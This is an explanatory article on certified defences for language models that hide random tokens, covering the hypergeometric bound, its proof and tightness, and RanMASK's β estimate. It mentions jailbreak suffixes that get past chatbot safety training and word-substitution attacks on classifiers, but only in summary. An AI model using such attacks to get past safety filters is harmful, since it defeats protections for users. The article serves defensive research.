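# Randomized token ablation as a certified defence for language models: the hypergeometric bound and its assumptions

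## What does it mean to certify a model by hiding random tokens?

Randomized token ablation is a way of classifying text that can come with a proof that an attacker who changes no more than a stated number of words cannot change the result. The defender makes many copies of a text, hides a random selection of tokens in each, runs a language model on every copy and returns the most common label. Tokens are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that a language model takes as input. To ablate a token is to hide it from the model by replacing it with a mask symbol, switching off the model's attention to it, or deleting it. If an attacker alters only a few tokens, all of them are hidden in many of the copies, and those copies get the same labels as they would have without the attack. The proof consists of counting these copies.

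The attacks in question use adversarial examples, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as inputs whose classification an attacker can change, often with a minimal alteration. In text, changing a single word can be enough. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. It labelled "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" positive, but labelled the sentence negative when "untouched" replaced "intact". Spelling "worthwhile" with a zero reversed the label on another review. Chatbots have the same weakness. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that appending one string of tokens to a request can get past the safety training of several models, as Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations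 via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*.

Most defences against such edits rest on tests showing that few known attacks succeed. This approach has a poor record. NIST lists one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented thirteen defences, in each case using attacks designed for the specific defence. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, concluded that surviving existing attacks does not prove a defence is secure in general. A certified defence instead sets a budget, such as three changed tokens, and comes with a proof that no change within that budget alters the output. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet and attackers who know all the model's parameters.

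Levine and Feizi's experiments on images give both kinds of number for one classifier. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their proof covered any change of up to 8 pixels for the median image, at 95% confidence. Their attack on the same classifier needed a median of 31 pixels. The true breaking point for a typical digit is therefore above 8 pixels and no higher than 31. The attack result is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack might succeed with as few as 9 pixels.

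### A five-token example

Suppose a classifier sorts headlines into sport, business and world news, and each word counts as one token. An attacker changes the headline "Striker scores late penalty kick" by replacing "striker" with "broker". The ℓ0 distance between the two headlines is the number of positions at which they differ, here 1. It would also be 1 if the attacker had only misspelled the word as "str1ker", because each changed position counts once regardless of how much the word changes. The distance applies to texts of equal length, so an inserted word, which shifts every word after it, needs separate treatment.

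The attacker could change any of d = 5 tokens and changes r = 1 of them. The defender keeps k = 2 tokens in each copy and hides the other three, so the retention rate k/d is 40%. There are ten ways to choose two tokens out of five, and the table shows what the model receives in each case, with a dot for each hidden token.

| Positions kept | Copy of the original headline | Copy of the altered headline |
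|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | striker scores · · · | broker scores · · · |
| 1, 3 | striker · late · · | broker · late · · |
| 1, 4 | striker · · penalty · | broker · · penalty · |
| 1, 5 | striker · · · kick | broker · · · kick |
| 2, 3 | · scores late · · | identical |
| 2, 4 | · scores · penalty · | identical |
| 2, 5 | · scores · · kick | identical |
| 3, 4 | · · late penalty · | identical |
| 3, 5 | · · late · kick | identical |
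| 4, 5 | · · · penalty kick | identical |

The base classifier is the model that labels one such copy. A label's vote share is the fraction of all the subsets, here ten, on which the base classifier returns that label. The leading label's share is denoted p_A and the runner-up's p_B. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover a single run of the base classifier on the full headline.

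Six of the ten copies are the same before and after the attack, so at most four votes can change. Every token belongs to exactly four of the ten pairs, so this limit holds no matter which word the attacker replaces or what he writes in its place.

Suppose that the base classifier labels all ten original copies as sport. An attacker who changes one token can turn at most the four affected copies into votes for business, so sport still wins by six to four and the smoothed classifier's label doesn't change. If the attacker changes two tokens, only the three copies whose pairs come from the remaining words are unaffected. The other seven votes can move, so the label is no longer guaranteed. The certified radius is the largest number of changed tokens, r, for which the smoothed classifier's label is proved not to change. For this headline it is 1.

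That result needed a unanimous vote. If the base classifier had labelled "late penalty" business, as it might if it had learned from a lot of tax news, the vote would start at nine to one. Losing four votes would then make it five to five, and a tie guarantees nothing, so the certified radius would drop to 0. The proof has to hold for whichever replacement does the most damage, so it counts every copy that contains a changed token as lost, even though "broker · · · kick" might well still be labelled sport. A smoothed classifier may well withstand more changes than its certificate covers.

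Keeping more tokens makes classification easier but weakens the guarantee. If each copy of the same headline keeps one word, there are five copies, and changing a word affects only one of them. A unanimous vote would then survive two changes, but the base classifier would have to recognise a sports story from the word "late" alone. With three words per copy, the task is easier but there is no guarantee, because any given word appears in six of the ten copies and one change can overturn even a unanimous vote.

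Real texts have too many subsets to list. There are about 126 trillion ways to keep half the tokens in a 50-token message. So the defender draws a random sample of copies, usually thousands, and accepts a small probability α that the resulting certificate is wrong.

### From pixels to prompts

Before voting over random variations of an input was used on text, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) applied it to images by adding random noise, a technique called randomized smoothing. They proved that if one label is sufficiently more likely than the others under the noise, the smoothed classifier's label stays constant within a certain distance of the image. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign* (2026) calls that distance the certified radius. The noise adds small numbers to the brightness of pixels, and the distance measures the overall size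 of the change. Neither is well suited to defending against an attacker who changes a few pixels drastically and leaves the rest alone.

Levine and Feizi defended against that attacker in November 2019 by removing pixels instead of blurring them as Cohen and colleagues had. Each copy of an image kept a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels, 45 out of 784 in their best MNIST setting, and the smoothed classifier still labelled 96.7% of the digits correctly. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had dropped pixels earlier in 2019 as a practical defence without a certificate, and Levine and Feizi added the proof.

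*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, published at AAAI in 2020, encodes a missing pixel with a symbol distinct from black, white or any grey. Lee and colleagues, working at the same time, filled the dropped positions with random values, which leaves the base classifier unable to tell real pixels from random ones. Their median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for ablation.

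The counting doesn't depend on pixels, and Zeng and colleagues applied it to words in 2021 under the name RanMASK. Earlier certified defences for text covered only synonym substitution and assumed that the defender knew the attacker's list of synonyms. Zeng and colleagues objected that no defender can know this. Some attacks use tables with up to 50 synonyms for a word, others generate replacements as they go, and others misspell words. A certificate based on hiding words doesn't need the list because, as in the headline example, a copy that hides every altered word is the same whatever the attacker wrote there.

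Texts vary in length, whereas the images in a data set are all the same size, so RanMASK keeps a fixed proportion of the words rather than a fixed number. It replaces the other words with the mask symbol from BERT's training, in which the model learned to fill in missing words. Zeng and colleagues also tried to tighten the bound with an extra factor, β, which a later section examines. The journal version (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *Computational Linguistics* under the same title.

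Researchers then turned to large language models. Ji and colleagues published a related method, self-denoised smoothing, in 2024 (cited in *AdaptDel*, a 2025 paper on token-deletion certificates). Delattre and colleagues name two more certified defences against malicious prompts, from 2024 and 2025. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on Levine and Feizi's counting argument and applies it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, with two labels, refusal and compliance.

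Unlike a headline, a chat prompt has a fixed part, made up of the operator's instructions and the formatting around the user's message, and the model does not work properly without it. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep that part in every copy and hide tokens only in the user's message. Here d is the number of tokens in the message alone, which assumes that the attacker cannot change the rest. Each copy keeps the full length of the prompt, and a setting inside the model stops it from attending to the hidden tokens. This avoids using a mask symbol, which models like Llama were not trained with, and avoids deleting tokens, which would shift the positions of those that remain.

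Later papers extend the argument beyond text classification. *RobustMask* (2025) masks words at random to protect models that rank documents, and *SMSR* (2026) applies the same structure to entries in an AI agent's memory, where an attacker controls a bounded number of the entries.

### The same label, right or wrong

A certificate with radius r proves that the smoothed classifier returns the same label for this text and every text within ℓ0 distance r of it. It does not prove that the label is correct. If the base classifier had labelled all ten copies of the football headline "business", the certificate would have been just as strong, and the attacker could not have changed the label within that radius, even to correct it.

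The literature slightly blurs the distinction between a stable label and a correct one. Zeng and colleagues call a model certified robust when it is guaranteed to give the correct answer, but their theorem proves only that the label stays at some class c. The answer is correct only if c is also the true class. Levine and Feizi likewise record no certified robustness for an image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. These conventions work on test data, where the true labels are known. They underlie the usual summary figure, certified accuracy at r, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The true label of a new message is unknown, so the certificate can guarantee only that the predicted label stays the same within the certified radius.

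Keeping the label constant can even be a mistake. Suppose the task is to decide whether the striker scored. Replacing "scores" with "misses" changes one token and reverses the correct answer, but a certificate of radius 1 would guarantee that the label stays the same. The ℓ0 distance counts changed tokens regardless of their meaning, so the guarantee applies equally to a harmless typo and a reversal of the facts.

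For chatbots, a certified verdict can be stable without being safe. Cheng and colleagues describe their result as a "deterministic certificate of safety", but they set out to prove that the altered prompt gets the same label as the original. Their algorithm attaches a radius to whichever label wins the vote, so a dangerous request that the smoothed classifier wrongly passes as safe can also receive a certificate, with a large radius if the vote was lopsided. Delattre and colleagues, whose filter judges text and images together, avoid this by certifying only the verdict "unsafe", which an attacker with a harmful request wants to overturn.

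Even when a verdict is correct and certified, the certificate covers only a label, not the text the model goes on to generate. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists step-by-step text generation and instruction following among the things that remain hard to certify end to end.

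## How does the hypergeometric distribution produce the guarantee?

In the headline example, six of the ten possible word pairs left out the word the attacker replaced, and the guarantee followed from that count. Longer texts have too many subsets to list, so a formula is used to calculate the share that contain no changed token. This formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many marked items are drawn from a finite collection when nothing is put back.

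### Drawing tokens without replacement

Picture an urn that holds d balls, r of them red. Someone draws k balls at random and puts none back. The probability that exactly j of the drawn balls are red is

C(r, j) × C(d − r, k − j) / C(d, k)

where C(n, m) stands for the number of ways to choose m things out of n. The denominator counts every possible draw. The numerator counts the draws with exactly j red balls, which take j balls from the r red ones and the remaining k − j from the others.

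In token ablation, the balls are the positions the attacker could change, the red balls are the ones he did change, and the draw is the subset the defender shows to the model. A subset cannot contain the same position twice, so the draw is without replacement. Every subset of size k is equally likely, so the probabilities are the same whether the attacker changes the first r tokens, the last r or the r most important ones.

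Suppose that a text has 100 tokens, the defender keeps ten of them in each copy and the attacker changes five. By arithmetic from the formula, 58.4% of the subsets contain no changed token, 33.9% contain one, 7.0% contain two and 0.7% contain three or more. The certificate uses only the 58.4%. Setting j = 0 in the formula gives

P0 = C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

The proof uses only the probability that a copy contains no changed tokens, because it assumes the attack succeeds on every other copy. Cheng and colleagues at one point describe a clean subset as one with "zero or sufficiently few adversarial tokens", but their formula counts only the subsets with zero. It has to, because including subsets with a few would require knowing how the model responds to them.

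P0 can also be worked out one changed token at a time. The first changed token is outside the subset with probability (d − k)/d. If it is, then d − 1 positions remain, of which d − k − 1 are hidden, so the second changed token is also hidden with probability (d − k − 1)/(d − 1). Continuing to the last changed token gives a product of r fractions:

P0 = (d − k)/d × (d − k − 1)/(d − 1) × … × (d − k − r + 1)/(d − r + 1)

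For a single change, only the first fraction is left, so P0 = 1 − k/d. Δ = 1 − P0 is then k/d, the retention rate. In the headline example, this was 40%, or four copies in ten.

### Why no vote share can move by more than Δ

The central result is Theorem 1 of Levine and Feizi, which states that if two inputs differ in at most r positions, then for every label, its vote shares on the two inputs differ by at most Δ. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that the proof relies on the law of total probability, the rule that the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can occur.

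The proof uses one random subset of positions for both the original text x and the altered text x′, so both copies show and hide the same positions. The defender never does this in practice, because he has only one of the two texts. The proof can do it because each text's vote shares are averages over all subsets, and pairing the subsets across the two texts doesn't change either average. Cheng and colleagues call this step a coupling, the usual term in probability theory for two random draws arranged to coincide as often as possible. The two copies are identical whenever the subset contains none of the changed positions, which happens with probability P0.

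Now pick any label, say "sport", and split its vote share on each text into two parts, according to whether the subset contains a changed token:

share on x = a + b

share on x′ = a′ + b′

Here a is the fraction of all subsets that contain no changed token and on which the base classifier returns "sport" for x, and b is the fraction that contain at least one changed token and give the same result. The fractions a′ and b′ are the same quantities for x′.

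If a subset contains no changed token, the two copies are the same, so the base classifier returns the same label for both. Hence a = a′. Subtracting one line from the other cancels these parts and leaves

share on x′ − share on x = b′ − b

The subsets with at least one changed token make up a fraction Δ of the total. Both b and b′ therefore lie between 0 and Δ, so their difference lies between −Δ and +Δ, as the theorem states. If the attacker changes fewer than r tokens, the bound still holds because fewer changes cannot increase Δ.

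In the headline example, all ten original copies got the label "sport", so a was 0.6 and b was 0.4. In the worst case, every copy with the word "broker" gets another label, so b′ is 0 and the share for "sport" drops by 0.4, which is the limit.

The argument does not depend on the vocabulary size, the meaning of the words, the model's architecture or the method of attack.

### From a bounded shift to a certified label

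A limit on how far the votes can move becomes a certificate once the leading label has enough votes to spare. Levine and Feizi give two conditions for this. The simpler one, the majority condition, is

p_A − Δ > 1/2

The attack can lower the leading label's share of the votes by at most Δ. If the label still has more than half of the votes after that, no other label can match it, so the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same.

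The other condition also takes account of the runner-up. After the attack the leading label still has at least p_A − Δ, and every other label has at most p_B + Δ. The leading label is safe if the lower of these limits is above the higher, which gives the margin condition:

p_A − p_B > 2Δ

The factor of 2 arises because moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes. Cheng and colleagues derive the same inequality in their proof, but their theorem as printed has 1 − 2P0 on the right-hand side instead of 2(1 − P0).

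With only two labels, the two conditions are the same. The runner-up then has all the remaining votes, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the margin condition becomes 2p_A − 1 > 2Δ. This simplifies to the majority condition, p_A > 1/2 + Δ. Using the runner-up's vote share therefore doesn't improve the guarantee for a filter that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe.

With three or more labels, p_B is at most 1 − p_A and often much less. The margin condition then holds whenever the majority condition does, and sometimes when it doesn't. Suppose a topic classifier has twelve labels, and the leading label gets 45% of the votes while each of the others gets 5%. The majority condition certifies nothing because the leading label has less than half the votes. The margin condition holds for any Δ below 0.20, because the gap is 0.40. If 10 of 100 tokens are kept, this certifies the prediction against two changed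 tokens. The margin condition's advantage is largest when the opposing votes are spread over many labels, and it disappears when they all go to one label.

These calculations take p_A and p_B as known, but in practice the defender estimates them from a sample. The margin condition then requires the limits on all the labels' shares to hold at once, which Levine and Feizi point out can make the estimates looser when there are many labels. They used the majority condition in their experiments, even on ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 labels. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting malicious software, also leaves out the runner-up because estimating its share is inefficient.

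### One hundred tokens, ten kept

The table lists values calculated from the formulas for a text of 100 tokens with ten kept in each copy. The fourth column gives the vote share that the leading label must exceed under the majority condition, and the last column gives Δ for a defender who masks each token independently with probability 0.9.

| Changed tokens (r) | P0 | Δ | p_A must exceed | Δ, independent masking |
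|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.191 | 0.691 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.773 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.348 | 0.848 | 0.344 |
| 5 | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.916 | 0.410 |
| 6 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.978 | 0.469 |
| 7 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 1.033 | 0.522 |

If 95% of the copies get the leading label, the certified radius is 5. Five changes can lower that share to 0.534, which is still a majority, but six could lower it to 0.472. If the vote is unanimous, six changes can lower the share only to 0.522, so the label still holds a majority. Certifying seven changes would require a vote share above 1, so no classifier can do it at this retention rate.

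Each further change does slightly less damage than the one before. The first affects 10% of the subsets, while the seventh adds only 5.6 percentage points, because many of the subsets that contain the seventh changed token already contain another one. Multiplying the number of changes by 10% would give 0.60 for six changes instead of 0.478, and the defender would wrongly conclude that even a unanimous vote could not survive five changes.

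Improving the classifier has a limited effect on the radius. Raising the vote share from 0.60 to 0.95 increases the radius from 0 to 5 changes, but raising it to 1 adds only one more.

### Masking each token independently

Instead of drawing exactly k tokens, a defender can decide separately for each token whether to hide it, as if tossing a biased coin. If each token stays visible with probability k/d, all r changed tokens are hidden with probability

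P0 = (1 − k/d)^r

The rest of the proof stays the same. For five changes in the example, this gives P0 = 0.590, compared with 0.584 for subsets of a fixed size.

The two values differ because the defender keeps a fixed number of tokens. Keeping exactly ten tokens out of 100 hides exactly 90. If the first changed token is among those 90, then 89 of the other 99 tokens are hidden, so the second changed token is hidden with probability 89/99, or about 0.899, instead of 0.900. The probability falls slightly with each further changed token that is hidden. Under independent masking, each token is hidden with probability 0.9 regardless of the others.

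Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, proved that independent masking always gives the smaller Δ when the attacker makes more than one change. They studied classifiers for nodes in a network, such as papers in a citation network, and masked all of a node's features at once. Huang and colleagues extended the result to token sequences by comparing the two products factor by factor.

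The result assumes that the base classifier gets equally good vote shares either way, a condition that Huang and colleagues include but that may not hold for short texts. With independent masking, the number of visible tokens varies from copy to copy. In the 100-token example it averages ten with a standard deviation of three, so some copies show only four or five tokens. For a ten-token message with a retention rate of 20%, Δ for three changes works out to 0.533 with fixed-size subsets, which rules out a certificate, and 0.488 with independent masking, which permits one if p_A is above 0.988. But independent masking hides all ten tokens in 10.7% of the copies, and the base classifier must give all these blank copies the same label, regardless of the message. No other label can reach a share of 0.988, so the third change can be certified only for the label that the classifier gives to blank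 copies.

The difference between the formulas hardly matters for long inputs. For a file of 250,000 bytes with 0.5% kept and 137 changed, the two values of P0 differ by about 0.0001. Huang and colleagues compared fixed-size ablation with random deletion, which decides independently whether to delete each byte of a program file. When both methods hid the same proportion of bytes, deletion had the higher certified accuracy at every radius. This advantage must have come mainly from something other than the formulas, probably the base classifiers, since the ablation model learned more slowly and ended training with a higher error.

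### A ceiling that no classifier can raise

Every retention rate limits the number of changes that can be certified, however good the classifier is. In the 100-token example, seven changes exceeded that limit. A vote share cannot exceed 1, so the majority condition fails once Δ reaches 1/2. The margin condition fails at the same point because the gap between two vote shares cannot exceed 1 either. A certificate is therefore possible only if more than half of all subsets contain no changed token.

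This puts a limit on the retention rate. Each of the r fractions whose product is P0 is at most 1 − k/d, and 1 − k/d is never more than e^(−k/d). Multiplying r of them together gives

P0 ≤ e^(−rk/d)

For P0 to be above 1/2, the average number of changed tokens in a copy, rk/d, must be below the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69. The defender therefore cannot certify anything unless the retention rate k/d is below 0.69/r.

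Meeting this limit doesn't guarantee a certificate, and for small r the exact requirement is noticeably stricter. For a single change, Δ equals k/d, so the retention rate must be below one half to certify even one changed token, regardless of text length or model quality. Two changes require a retention rate below about 29%, five require less than 13% and ten less than 7%.

A longer text does not raise the ceiling if the defender keeps the same proportion of it. At a retention rate of 10%, the limit is six changes whether the text has 100 tokens or 1,000. The ceiling rises if the base classifier needs only a small number of tokens, however long the text is. If ten tokens are enough to recognise the topic of the 1,000-token text, the retention rate can drop to 1% and the ceiling rises to 66 changes. That is 6.6% of the text, close to the 6% limit for the 100-token text, where the defender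 also keeps ten tokens. The rule can be rearranged as r/d < 0.69/k, so the proportion of changed tokens that a defender can hope to certify depends on how many tokens the base classifier needs to see.

Scholten and colleagues contrast this ceiling with randomized smoothing by Gaussian noise, in which the certified radius grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity. Any noisy image could have come from either the original image or the altered one, so a base classifier that gives one label to every noisy version of the original must give the same label to the noisy versions of the altered image. With ablation, a copy that shows the word "broker" could not have come from the original headline, so even a unanimous vote on the original does not determine that copy's label.

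Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, show a trade-off between the ceiling and the quality of the classifier. The ceilings in the second column are calculated for images of 784 pixels, and the other figures come from their experiments.

| Pixels kept (k) | Ceiling on the radius | Median certified radius | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | none | 32.3% |
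| 20 | 26 | 3 | 90.3% |
| 45 | 11 | 8 | 96.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 98.8% |

With five pixels per copy, the bound would allow a radius of up to 101, but the smoothed classifier gets most of the digits wrong, so it has no median certificate. With 100 pixels, it is nearly always right, and its median radius of 4 is one below the maximum possible. The median radius is largest between these two settings, where the classifier is accurate enough but Δ still grows slowly with the number of changed pixels. At 45 pixels, certifying a radius of 8 requires a vote share above about 0.88.

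In some experiments, the median certified radius reaches the ceiling. Huang and colleagues deleted 90%, 95%, 97% or 99% of the bytes in program files and obtained median radii of 6, 13, 22 and 68 bytes, respectively, on one of their two data sets. These are the largest radii arithmetically possible at those deletion rates, so a better classifier could not have increased the radius for at least half of the files. Such a median reflects the chosen deletion rate and is little evidence of how hard the classifier is to fool, except that it shows the votes were nearly unanimous.

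The value of 1/2 in these calculations comes from letting the label with the most votes win. A defender who cares more about one kind of mistake can set a different threshold. Huang and colleagues did this for malicious files, since attackers have little reason to disguise a harmless file as a harmful one. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the ordinary vote gave a median radius of 137 bytes. Lower thresholds for the malicious label raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. A radius of 582 is possible only if the share of malicious-looking copies needed to flag a file is about 5% or lower. By the same arithmetic, the guarantee for a "harmless" verdict could then cover at most 11 changed bytes. Delattre and colleagues also use a low threshold for their "unsafe" verdicts.

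### Inputs that come in parts

A defender may prefer to treat some parts of an input separately, such as an instruction and an attached document, or a picture and its caption. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) derives the certificate for systems that combine several kinds of data, such as camera images and depth measurements in a self-driving car. Its method draws a separate random subset from each part.

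Suppose that the first part has d₁ changeable tokens, of which the defender keeps k₁ and the attacker changes r₁, and that d₂, k₂ and r₂ are the corresponding numbers for the second part. The combined copy is the same before and after the attack only if both subsets miss all the changed tokens. The two draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P0 = C(d₁ − r₁, k₁)/C(d₁, k₁) × C(d₂ − r₂, k₂)/C(d₂, k₂)

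The rest of the proof is the same as before, with Δ = 1 − P0. For an attacker who only replaces elements, Wang and colleagues' theorem reduces to the margin condition, apart from a small correction for rounding.

Separate sampling helps when the defender knows that one part is more exposed than the other. For example, an attacker might be able to change one token of a 50-token instruction and five tokens of a 50-token document. If the defender keeps 15 tokens of the instruction and two of the document, P0 is 0.70 × 0.81, or 0.57, so Δ is 0.43 and a vote share above 0.93 gives a certificate. Drawing 17 tokens from all 100 at once would give a Δ of 0.68 for six changes, which is too high for any vote share to give a certificate. But the guarantee from separate sampling depends on where the changes fall. If the attacker could make all six in the instruction, P0 would fall to 0.10.

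Cheng and colleagues' chat prompts are the extreme case because the operator's instructions stay visible in every copy. The attacker is assumed unable to change these instructions, so they contribute a factor of 1 and P0 depends only on the user's message. If the attacker could change even one token of the instructions, that token would appear in every copy, the factor would be 0 and there would be no certificate.

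Hiding parts of both inputs also makes the base classifier's task harder when the answer depends on a combination of the two. If the verdict depends on one word of a caption and one detail of a picture, and each appears in 10% of the copies, both appear together in only 1%. Delattre and colleagues tried separate subsampling in the style of *MMCert* on memes whose picture and caption were hateful only in combination. Whatever proportion they kept, the share of "unsafe" votes was too low to certify any of the memes.

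## Can the bound be made stronger?

Jia and colleagues showed that no proof using only the vote shares can certify more changes than this bound, even though the bound counts every copy that shows a changed token as lost. For every attack beyond the certified radius, they constructed a base classifier that has the same vote shares on the original text but under which the leading label no longer wins on the altered text. A stronger certificate therefore requires more information about the classifier. RanMASK, the word-masking method of Zeng and colleagues, adds such information through a factor called β, but its estimate of β breaks the guarantee.

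### Three groups of copies

Jia and colleagues sort the ablated copies of the two texts into three groups. Copies that show a word the attacker replaced can come only from the original, copies that show a replacement can come only from the altered text, and the rest can come from either. The shared group has C(d − r, k) members, and each of the other groups has C(d, k) − C(d − r, k). For the headline in which "broker" replaces "striker", four copies can come only from the original, four only from the altered headline, and six from either.

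The base classifier labels each of these 14 copies. The defender sees the votes on the ten copies of the original headline and wants to know the worst possible vote on the altered one. Suppose nine of the ten original copies are labelled "sport". In the worst case, those nine include all four copies that show "striker", which the attack removes. The other five are shared with the altered headline, so at least five votes for "sport" remain.

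This is a simple case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. A tester sees one outcome and must decide which of two probability distributions produced it. He wants to detect the second distribution as often as possible while keeping the rate of false alarms within a fixed limit. By the lemma, his best strategy is to rank all outcomes by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability under the second distribution divided by the probability under the first, and to select outcomes from the highest ratio down until the false alarm rate reaches the limit.

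In the certificate, the two distributions are a random copy of the original text and a random copy of the altered text. The allowance is p_A, and the aim is to find the smallest share the leading label could have after the attack. All copies of a text are equally likely, so the ratio is infinite for copies that come only from the original, 1 for shared copies and 0 for copies that come only from the altered text. Assigning copies to the leading label in that order leaves it with a share of p_A − Δ after the attack, provided that p_A is at least Δ. Assigning copies to the runner-up in the reverse order gives its largest possible share, p_B + Δ, because copies that come only from the altered text add Δ to its share without counting in the original vote.

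These are the limits that Levine and Feizi derived from the law of total probability. The lemma shows that each of them is attainable.

### A classifier that reaches the limit

To prove that the radius is the best possible, Jia and colleagues need one classifier that reaches both limits at once. Suppose the certified radius is R and the attacker changes R + 1 tokens. The classifier gives the leading label to every copy that can come only from the original, and to enough shared copies to bring that label's share to p_A. It gives the runner-up label to a different set of shared copies, with share p_B, and to every copy that can come only from the altered text. The remaining shared copies get other labels.

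On the original text, this classifier produces exactly the vote the defender observed. On the altered text, the leader has p_A − Δ and the runner-up has p_B + Δ. The margin condition fails at R + 1 changes, so the leader is level or behind. In the nine-to-one headline example, the classifier labels as sport the four copies that show "striker" and five of the six shared copies. It labels as business the sixth shared copy and all four copies that show "broker". The altered headline then ties at five to five, so no proof based on vote shares could have certified even one change.

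The theorem has three conditions, two of which ensure that a classifier with the stated votes can exist. The lower limit on the leader's share and the upper limit on the runner-up's must sum to at most 1, and the leader's lower limit plus the upper limits of all other labels must sum to at least 1. Vote shares that the defender knows exactly always meet both conditions. The third is C(d − R − 2, k − 1) ≥ 1, which means the text has at least R + k + 1 tokens. The proof uses this condition only for systems that return several labels.

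The constructed classifier depends on the attack, because it votes against the leading class whenever its input contains one of the attacker's replacements. A trained language model may behave nothing like this, but we can't prove that from its vote shares on the original text.

### Small gains from rounding and better estimates

Jia and colleagues found a slight improvement. Every vote share is a whole number of subsets divided by C(d, k), so a defender can round the estimated lower bound on p_A up to the next multiple of 1/C(d, k), and round the upper bound on the runner-up's share down to the previous multiple.

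This rounding matters when there are few subsets. If each copy of the five-word headline shows one word, the vote share can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so an estimated lower limit of 0.65 implies a share of at least 0.8. Changing one word can reduce the share by 0.2. Subtracting that from the unrounded limit leaves 0.45, which fails the majority condition, but subtracting it from the rounded limit leaves 0.6, which passes. For a text of 100 tokens with ten kept, there are about 17 trillion subsets, and the gain from rounding is too small to matter. On ImageNet and CIFAR10, another set of photographs, Jia and colleagues found negligible differences in certified accuracy.

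Better estimates of the vote shares helped more. Levine and Feizi assumed that all votes not proved to belong to the leader might belong to the runner-up. Jia and colleagues instead estimated limits on all the labels' shares together. For one changed pixel, this raised certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% on CIFAR10 and from 60.2% to 63.4% on ImageNet. The formula for Δ stayed the same.

They also extended the bound to systems that return a list of labels. To push a label off a list of three, the attacker must lift three rivals above it, dividing the votes he gains among them. In the earlier example of a topic classifier with twelve labels, the leader was certain to stay first if Δ was below 0.20. Similar arithmetic shows that it is certain to stay in the top three if Δ is below 0.30. With ten of 100 tokens kept, that covers three changes instead of two. For such lists, the proof does not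 settle whether one more change could be certified, so the paper's title calls the result "almost tight".

### What β measures

Jia and colleagues suggested that future work could use information about the base classifier to certify larger radii. RanMASK's β is information of this kind. It is the leading label's vote share among only those subsets that contain a changed position, measured on the original text. Zeng and colleagues prove that an attack lowers the leading label's share by at most βΔ, so their certificate requires

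p_A − βΔ > 1/2

The proof again splits the leading label's share into a, from subsets without a changed position, and b, from subsets with one, which becomes b′ after the attack. The loss is b − b′, which cannot exceed b. Subsets with a changed position make up a fraction Δ of the total, and the leading label wins a fraction β of them, so b = βΔ. Therefore

p_A − βΔ = a

The refined condition requires the leading label's votes from unaffected subsets to make up more than half of all votes. This is valid because the plain bound subtracts the whole of Δ, as if every affected subset had originally voted for the leading label. Some may have voted for another label, and changing their votes takes none away from the leading label.

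The nine-to-one headline shows how the correction works. The only copy labelled business is "late penalty". If the attacker replaces "late" or "penalty", he affects four copies, three of which had voted for sport, so β is 0.75 and six of the ten votes are safe. If he replaces "striker", "scores" or "kick", all four affected copies had voted for sport, so β is 1 and only five votes are safe. A certificate has to cover whichever word the attacker picks, so the radius is still 0.

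Zeng and colleagues write that β is "always positive and far less than 1 by its definition". But the definition allows any value from 0 to 1, and if the vote is unanimous, β is 1 for every choice of positions. They justify the factor by observing that hiding a few words of an adversarial text often restores the correct label. That observation concerns copies of the altered text, so it is relevant to b′, which their proof drops, and gives no reason to expect a small β.

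Even using the exact value of β cannot increase the largest radius that can be certified. Subsets with no changed token make up a fraction P0 of the total, so a is at most P0, and a certificate still requires P0 to be more than one half.

### How RanMASK estimates β

The defender doesn't know which positions an attacker will choose, so Zeng and colleagues estimate β by drawing random sets of r positions. For each set, their algorithm draws random subsets of k positions to show the model, discards those that don't overlap the set, and calculates the leading label's vote share among the rest. The estimate of β is the average of these shares over all the sets, so it describes an attacker who picks words at random.

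They then compared the average with p_A, using 200 random sets and 10,000 subsets for each. The texts came from AG News, which contains news items sorted by topic, and SST2, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide, stayed below 0.000025 on AG News and below 0.0000175 on SST2. They concluded that p_A can stand in for β and used it in all their later experiments. Their certification algorithm sets β to the share of sampled copies that voted for the leading label.

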